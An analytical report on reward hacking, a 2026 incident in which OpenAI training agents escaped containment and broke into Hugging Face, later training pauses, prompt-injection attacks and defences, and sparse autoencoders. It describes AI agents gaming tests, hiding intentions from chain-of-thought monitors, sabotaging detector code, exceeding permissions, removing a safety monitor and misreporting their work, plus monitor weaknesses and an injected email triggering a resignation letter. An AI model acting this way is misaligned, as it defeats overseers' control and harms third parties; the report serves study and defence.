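*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes reward hacking by a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks. The model learned two tricks that worked on practically every task. One ended the program early with a signal that meant success, and the other skipped the tests. GPT-4o, an older model that the researchers used as a monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only what the model did, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought, where the model often wrote that it was going to cheat.

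By the formula above, a detector that catches 95% of cheating only breaks even on tasks where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues also found a worse problem when they used the detector in training to penalise chains of thought that revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the detector no longer caught it. They recommended leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, at least for now, so that developers can still use it to see what a model is doing. This means accepting some cheating that a stricter reward might have removed.

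METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found the same fault in a finished product. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a more general set. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the timer. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had done what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten, so explaining the user's wishes more clearly is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

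Anthropic then tested whether learning to cheat on code affects how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers came with reasoning about how to appear safer than it was.

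According to the researchers, the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating also made it less trustworthy in other ways. They tested this by telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and has adopted it for training its Claude models. Ordinary safety training was less successful, because it made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

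Because MacDiarmid and colleagues planted the documents and picked vulnerable tasks, the 12% doesn't estimate how often a commercial model would sabotage anything. The experiment shows that a developer can remove most of the wider damage without first removing the cheating, which is encouraging for those who want to keep this kind of training. But a model that cheats on 99% of its tasks is no use as a programmer, so the developer still has to deal with the cheating.

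### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, which worked through many steps using software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some of these agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other, although many of them did not have permission to do either.

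An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI closed the route it had found, rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones mentioned on the message board. As the simple calculation would suggest, cheating was concentrated on tasks where honest work had almost no chance of success.

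The agents looked for solutions on other companies' computers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which investigated with the research organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

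Most of the agents had already worked out the answers from public material about ExploitGym. They kept going because they had also read that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Correcting a scoring program is therefore not a complete fix, because agents may act on a mistaken guess about what it rewards.

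OpenAI reviewed the records and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the rewards had reinforced the cheating. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident. The caution is reasonable, because nobody has trained the same model without those rewards for comparison. OpenAI also blames the agents' habit of never giving up, their readiness to adopt each other's goals, and communication habits that it thinks spread from tasks that trained agents to work together.

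Persistence is a particularly awkward cause because OpenAI wants it. In a July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI said that its earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, while the new one often kept trying, including by looking for a way around it.

OpenAI had also left out protections it already had. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. It used programs to monitor chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of those programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

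### The August pause

OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A week later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

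Another reason, besides the incident, was OpenAI's evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. A model with that ability could do far more harm if it cheated.

During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors now check every piece of text as a model produces it and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough programs. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

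OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters) that it monitors. The share of a whole computing cluster would usually be smaller, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats the figure as a fifth of one. If half of a company's computing went on monitored inference, the monitoring would add 10% to the total.

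eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organisations during tests.

OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the most favourable evidence for that decision. The company had built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with targets nearby that could tempt a model to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This is a big improvement, but the test closely resembles the incident OpenAI had just spent weeks studying, so a model that does well on it may be less safe in unfamiliar situations.

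### The September pause

The restarted programme ran for about three weeks before another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. OpenAI's report, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length, dates this to 20 September. (NDTV gives 2 September, probably a misprint.) The agent was searching a stored copy of the web for the author of a blog post. When it failed, it guessed which published test the question came from and looked for the answer there. When that also failed, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent its questions to an outside chatbot.

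OpenAI had written a safety case for this training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI applies the idea to training, before deployment, which makes sense if a model can break into other companies' computers during training.

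An advantage of a safety case is that people can check its assumptions one at a time. In its safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held up, since Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert came after 15 minutes. However, the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected it to, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they took about two and a half hours to shut it down.

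OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Those disclosures increased the pressure on OpenAI, but the company's report linked the pause to the separate escape on 20 September (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*).

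The company also abandoned the model involved, even though the reward had "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Reinforcement learning discourages an action by giving the model a low reward after it takes that action. Even with a perfect scoring program, a model may therefore have to do something dangerous before training can teach it not to. Better scoring can make the finished model safer, but training also needs a secure environment.

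OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained how on 23 October. Its most advanced models now train without any connection to the live internet and practise on a stored copy of the web. After July the company had reduced connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents assigned to attack its defences found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services".

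Earlier repairs mostly closed one escape route at a time. Training offline removes a whole class of them, but not all. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents still broke out of the simulated computers that contained them and found a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed the first problem and now monitors for the second.

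METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

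Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in the article, expects that cutting data centres off from the internet completely would be expensive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, launched at the start of September. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that had escaped on 20 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and sometimes misreported what it had done.

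According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the new model was less "lazy", giving up less often when a task became difficult, but worse at staying within its limits.

Scoring could produce such a trade-off. Suppose a developer rewards a model for stopping and admitting that it can't do a task. Success earns 1, stopping earns *q*, and the detector again catches a share *d* of cheating. On average, an honest attempt earns *s* and a cheating one earns 1 − *d*. For stopping to earn more than cheating but less than an honest attempt, *q* must be between 1 − *d* and *s*.

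If the detector catches 90% of cheating, *q* has to lie between 0.1 and *s*. A value of 0.2 works for a task that honest attempts solve 30% of the time, but no value works for one they solve 5% of the time, so the developer gets a model that either gives up too easily or cheats. Deducting points for cheating widens the range. A scoring program that could identify impossible tasks and reward stopping only on those would also widen it. OpenAI is working on programs that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task.

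None of the reporting establishes that the rewards caused GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. OpenAI gave up an improvement in persistence and an imminent launch because the model did not meet the company's safety standard.

### Repeated patching or better safeguards?

On one reading of this history, developers keep patching a method whose defect is structural. A scoring program measures something narrower than what its designers want, and stronger models are better at finding the difference. In 2016 the boat circled a lagoon, and by 2026 the agents were exploiting flaws that no human had reported. In July OpenAI closed one route, and the agents found another within days. After the August repairs, another agent escaped within about three weeks. Baker and colleagues' experiment suggests that detectors also become less effective when developers train models against them.

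The AI policy publication Transformer called the Hugging Face incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". The agents, which were not being tested for deception, broke into other companies' systems because it seemed a good way to reach the goal OpenAI had set them.

The main counter-evidence is that safeguards have improved a great deal. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents had regained access to the internet in July, but its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes in September. The September agent sent some questions to a chatbot, whereas the July agents had taken passwords and private data. In OpenAI's own tests, ordinary safeguards made attacks much rarer, and Astra avoided the traps that had caught its predecessor. Anthropic's inoculation prompting removed most of the wider misbehaviour with one line of text.

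OpenAI produced much of this favourable evidence itself, and outsiders' results are less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never gave in to temptation in OpenAI's test, but Mint reports that in the institute's simulations it was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that it depends on. Astra may have learned to resist the kind of temptation OpenAI had studied but also be better at other kinds of attack, and so complete more of them. The Vanguard USA also cites a report that, outside testing, an agent running on Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it.

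The two readings are partly compatible. No finite set of tests can specify everything a developer wants, so the defect is probably permanent. But engineers often live with permanent defects, and the important question is whether the remaining harm falls faster than the models' abilities grow. The evidence so far shows that escapes are detected more quickly, but not that models are losing the tendency to cheat on tasks they can't do.

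### What developers could do instead

The simplest alternative is to train models only on examples of good work. Imitation gives a model less incentive to fool a scoring program, but people have to write or check the examples, and it is hard for a model trained only this way to outperform whoever produced them. Developers already train on such examples as a first step, but stopping there would give up much of what reasoning models have gained.

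Another approach is to score each step of the work as well as the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks picked a correct solution from many candidates 78% of the time, against 72% for one trained only on final answers. The safer method also worked better here. But marking steps is much harder in a software project that takes days, and a reward model trained on people's judgements can make errors that another model learns to exploit.

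In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a related method called MONA. It rewards an agent for each action according to whether an overseer approves of it as a plan, and never according to the eventual outcome. An agent trained this way has no reason to set up a trick whose benefit comes many steps later. It also can't learn any good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise, so it may be less capable.

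Finally, developers could restrict automated scoring to tasks where it is very hard to fool. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts only valid ones, if somebody has stated the theorem correctly and the checker has no bugs. Few of the jobs companies want agents to do have a checker like that.

Each of these could replace part of the current training, and developers can combine them. But nobody has publicly shown that any of them matches automated scoring across programming, research and office work.

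### Should OpenAI have carried on?

OpenAI knew about reward hacking long before 2026, having published both the boat race and the 2025 experiments. It knew less about the particular danger in July. The team that saw disallowed internet access in May had crucial information that the people responsible for the response lacked. Keil and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in software projects. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must hear such news and who can stop a run.

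The company also kept investing, so it meets the first two parts of the three-part test. On the third part, the argument that automated scoring as a whole shows escalating commitment is weak. The method works very well on many tasks, and the alternatives are narrower or unproven at the same scale. OpenAI also did not behave like an organisation protecting its past spending. Within about ten weeks it deactivated a research model, abandoned a training run and shelved a product it had expected to release the following month.

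OpenAI's restarts are easier to criticise. It resumed the tests in early July without finding out what the agents had been doing. This was a mistake, and talking to the team that had noticed the agents might have prevented it. In August OpenAI said that it had "hardened and red-teamed" its research systems (red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses). A larger effort in the autumn found openings in almost every remaining service that gave models some connection to the internet. The earlier testing was evidently not thorough enough to support the safety case, and OpenAI could have done more of it before restarting its largest run. That would have meant further delay, which was unwelcome to OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, was telling reporters in August that it was urgent to prepare for similar models from elsewhere (quoted in eWeek).

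If OpenAI restarts too early, others also bear some of the risk. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Like the users who received flattering advice from GPT-4o, these organisations had no say in how the company trained its models.

Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. Before the next restart, OpenAI could have METR or another outside group measure how often its models cheat on tasks they have never solved, and publish the result. A rate that kept falling in tests OpenAI had not designed would support its decision to continue. If the rate stayed the same despite more repairs, the company would have much less reason to expect the next repair to be enough.

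## Prompt injection: releasing agents with a defect their makers call unsolved

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any outsider telling them to. An outsider can also make an agent do harm by planting text in a web page, email or other material the agent reads. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's tests of Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's attacking program put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

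OpenAI trained the agent to resist prompt injection attacks, but it does not expect ever to stop all of them. It has since released agents with more freedom to act.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. He imagines a recruitment system that tells a language model to score a CV it is given. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve the candidate, the model may follow that instruction.

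Databases used to have a similar problem. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting a visitor's text into a command in SQL, a language for databases. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats anything in the slot as a name, even if it looks like a command.

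A language model has no such slot. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. A developer can put labels around the CV, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Training can make the model likely to respect them, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. The next year, Greshake and colleagues described indirect attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the system but leaves text for it to find. David C thinks the analogy has become dangerous because it leads programmers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone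 who has fewer.

### What each defence can promise

Developers train models to rank instructions, so that the developer's come first, the user's come second, and text the agent reads has no authority. OpenAI also built an automated attacker that tests injections on a simulated agent and uses the agent's reasoning to improve them. OpenAI then trains the real agent against the attacks that worked. This training makes attacks succeed less often without removing any of the agent's abilities, but it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

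A filter is a separate program that checks text before the agent acts on it. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it will catch 90 attacks, miss 10 and raise 9,999 false alarms. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

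Developers can also make the agent ask its user before doing anything important. The Atlas agent asks before it buys something or sends an email. According to Blockchain News, a related OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url detects when an agent is about to send private data to a third party, then either shows the user the data and asks for approval or blocks the transfer. Confirmation works if people read the requests carefully, but someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests will probably approve the next one too. Asking less often would help, but the agent would then do more without permission.

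The last kind of defence limits what untrusted text can trigger. David C points to two papers from 2025, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In a simple version, a user asks for a summary of today's emails. One model, which sees only this request, writes a plan to open the emails, summarise them and show the user the summary. A second model reads the emails but can't use any tools, and ordinary software carries out the plan. A demand for the user's tax documents in one of the emails can't add a step to the plan.

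This guarantee is real but narrow. The email can still distort the summary, just as the hidden sentence can still raise the CV's score, because the model's task is to judge the CV. The design also rules out requests such as "go through my emails and do whatever they ask", because the plan would have to depend on the emails' contents. The ability to handle such requests is much of an agent's appeal.

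David C also likes a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported the results of attacks on 12 published defences. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were for prompt injection, and the others were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. The inventors of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against fixed collections of known attacks or with generic attack programs.

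Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that help the model keep track of the user's request had let through as few as 1% of known attacks but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

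They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These numbers don't measure how likely users are to fall victim. Real attackers rarely get so many attempts or so much feedback, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the study is good evidence that a near-perfect score against known attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will do against new ones. None of the 12 defences fixed the agent's plan in advance, so the study isn't evidence against designs that do.

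### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results on prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered that chance only to 57.1%.

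In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic compared two later models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The percentages below are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the figures in brackets show in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded. Both models reasoned before acting.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
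| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Using a browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The three tests differed in their attackers and safeguards. For the coding test, Anthropic reused what an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan had learned from attacking earlier models. In the computer test, the attacker optimised its attacks directly against the scenarios. Professional attackers supplied the attacks for the browser test. The safeguards in the first two tests were filters. In the browser test, Anthropic added a second program that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the filter and this program.

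Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor in all three settings. But an attacker needs only one success, and in the coding test, about 45 successful attempts out of 8,000 broke 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios is impressive, but a test of this size would still find none about one time in 20 if attacks could break 2.3% of all such scenarios. Each scenario also allowed only ten attempts. Anthropic had previously offered rewards to outsiders who could break its newest model, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5.

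A model that resists attacks in one setting may be vulnerable in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser test.

Anthropic also reports results from a test comparing models from different companies, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. The test used 1,130 attacks that had worked well against a range of models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, a weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticised.

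OpenAI's own tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) implies a rate of 0.21% for Sol's successor, Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may do worse against attackers that work differently.

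Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. This seems right, so the danger depends a lot on how many new situations developers put their agents into.

### Releases and admissions

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer. OpenAI followed with a browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025. It launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the month Nasr and colleagues published their study. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in an online document could manipulate Atlas's agent. Brave, which makes a rival browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

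In November Anthropic took its agent for the Chrome browser beyond a research preview. It reported that an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each test environment had succeeded 7.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. On a harder test by Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). Some competing models did far worse.

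On 8 December David C wrote that there was a good chance that developers would never properly mitigate prompt injection, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. On 22 December OpenAI wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that agent mode in Atlas "expands the security threat surface".

OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task didn't require an account, and warned against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". On 29 September 2026 it updated the Astra system card to describe a new product called dots, which are "always-on agents built to handle everything".

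### Normalised deviance or managed risk?

Two days after the NCSC article, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) recommended an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that AI companies, like NASA before the Challenger accident, are gradually coming to accept a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. Models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when someone tries to mislead them, yet companies let them take actions that matter. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their precautions or stop having people check the results. In Rehberger's words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

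Willison had wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection when it had not caused enough economic damage to make headlines. This lack of damage is weak evidence of safety, because criminals have little reason to attack agents until many people trust them with money and private data.

The usual reply is that most useful technology has risks that people manage but never eliminate. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to abolish and which haven't made email useless. It aims to find attacks before criminals do and make them more expensive. David C also says that organisations will have to manage the risk, but he is more worried about it. Databases became common on websites before most sites had dealt with SQL injection, and a decade of break-ins followed before safer methods became standard. He fears that the same will happen with AI, but with no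 complete fix to end the break-ins.

The comparison with scams is also imperfect. A scammer has to fool people one at a time, and people react differently, whereas millions of agents may run on the same model. Anthropic notes that one malicious page can compromise any agent that reads it. But a developer that discovers the attack can protect all those agents with one update, which nobody can do for people.

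Rehberger's diagnosis doesn't fit the security teams at OpenAI and Anthropic very well, since they look for new attacks, publish their failures and spend a lot on fixes. It may fit other parts of the industry better. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in June 2026, it found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models and only one, a set of 97 tasks, for Meta's Llama models. Google may well run unpublished tests, and its researchers helped produce some of the best work on the subject. Rehberger's warning probably applies most to the businesses and individuals who connect agents to their accounts and see them work without trouble for months.

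A company could show it is managing the risk by deciding in advance what rate of successful attacks or what loss to users would make it withdraw a feature. Without such a limit, it can find a reason to tolerate each new result, which is how people usually come to accept a known defect as normal.

### Has exposure grown faster than protection?

Agent developers fairly clearly meet the first two parts of the three-part test, since they have publicly admitted the defect and kept releasing agents that have it. Whether this is escalation depends on the third part, which concerns prospects and alternatives.

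Companies could not have avoided the defect by choosing a different kind of model, because no other kind could do the same work. They could realistically have waited, given agents less access, or used designs that restrict what untrusted text can trigger. Each option would have made agents safer but less useful. Whether the extra usefulness was worth the risk depends partly on whether protection has kept up with exposure.

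Suppose that agents come across malicious text *N* times a month, that a share *p* of these attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victims *L* on average. The total loss is

*N* × *p* × *L*

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra suggest that *p* fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If real attacks resemble GPT-Red's, the total loss has fallen unless *N* × *L* has grown by more than a factor of 18. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, *p* fell by a factor of 8.5 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

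The system cards include estimates of *p* but contain much less information about *N* and *L*, which depend on how many people use agents, how often criminals target them and what the agents can access. An always-on agent increases *N* because it reads more, often while its user is doing something else. It also increases *L* if it can use more accounts. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow.

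It is therefore unclear whether exposure has grown faster than protection overall. The evidence on the launch of Atlas is less favourable to OpenAI. In October 2025 its researchers helped show that published defences failed against determined attackers, and a month later attacks on leading models still often succeeded in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI could have had the agent start logged out of every website and let users grant access to one site at a time, but it only recommended this precaution to users. Starting logged out would have made the agent less convenient, but OpenAI would still have learned how people used it and how criminals attacked it.

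OpenAI had a better case for releasing agents in September 2026, because Astra resisted attacks far better than earlier models, at least in the company's own tests. But dots encourage the kind of open-ended delegation that OpenAI had warned users about nine months earlier. Greater resistance may justify this, depending on how the agents perform against people actually trying to steal from their users.

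Companies release agents because they expect people to pay for them, and none of this looks like a reluctance to waste past spending. Companies also don't bear all the harm when an attack succeeds. Some falls on the user, who may have accepted the risk, and some on people who never did, such as those whose private messages were in the user's inbox. As with GPT-4o, a developer may be acting in its own interests while others bear the harm.

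Outsiders could judge this better if developers reported how many real attacks their agents encounter and how many succeed. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use by customers for signs of misbehaviour, so it may have much of the data needed.

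## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a team that cut back

In March 2025 a research team at Google DeepMind said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after spending much of 2024 on them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a larger model's internal activity as a few active features, in the hope that people can understand what each one means. The team had tried its SAEs on a practical task, and a method that needed much less compute had done better.

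The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its decision to cut back work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a fairly clear example of de-escalation, but nine months later DeepMind released a much bigger collection of SAEs than its previous one.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A person can rarely interpret a single activation, because it may be high for text on several unrelated subjects. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has activations, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

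An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. Given activations *x*, its encoder estimates how much of each feature is present, and its decoder adds the features together in those amounts to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features)

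The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones. The second is a penalty of *λ* for each active feature. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once and nobody could interpret the result.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary holds "email" at (1, 0), "fraud" at (0, 1) and "fraudulent email" at (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations exactly with 3 of "email" and 4 of "fraud", or with 5 of "fraudulent email". If *λ* is 1, the penalty is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so training favours the second. DeepMind has found a real feature rather like this one, which seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Researchers can also turn features up to see how the model's output changes. When DeepMind turned up a set of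 "pirate" features, the model began generating text about plundering treasure.

In the same example, the "fraud" feature is off when the model reads a fraudulent email, so somebody watching only that feature would miss the fraud. Researchers call this weakness feature absorption. A second weakness is that the penalty can favor discarding information. For activations of (3, 4.5), an exact reconstruction has a loss of 2, but 5.4 of "fraudulent email" gives (3.24, 4.32) and has a loss of only 1.09.

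### Why DeepMind invested

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that SAEs could find readable features in small language models. Researchers didn't have to choose the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal something about a model that its developers had never thought to check. The more ambitious hope was for a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model was using, which would make deception much harder to hide.

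DeepMind released its first big collection of SAEs in August 2024, for its Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that high training costs were limiting research outside AI companies. They trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of two models and some layers of a third. The project used more than 20% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

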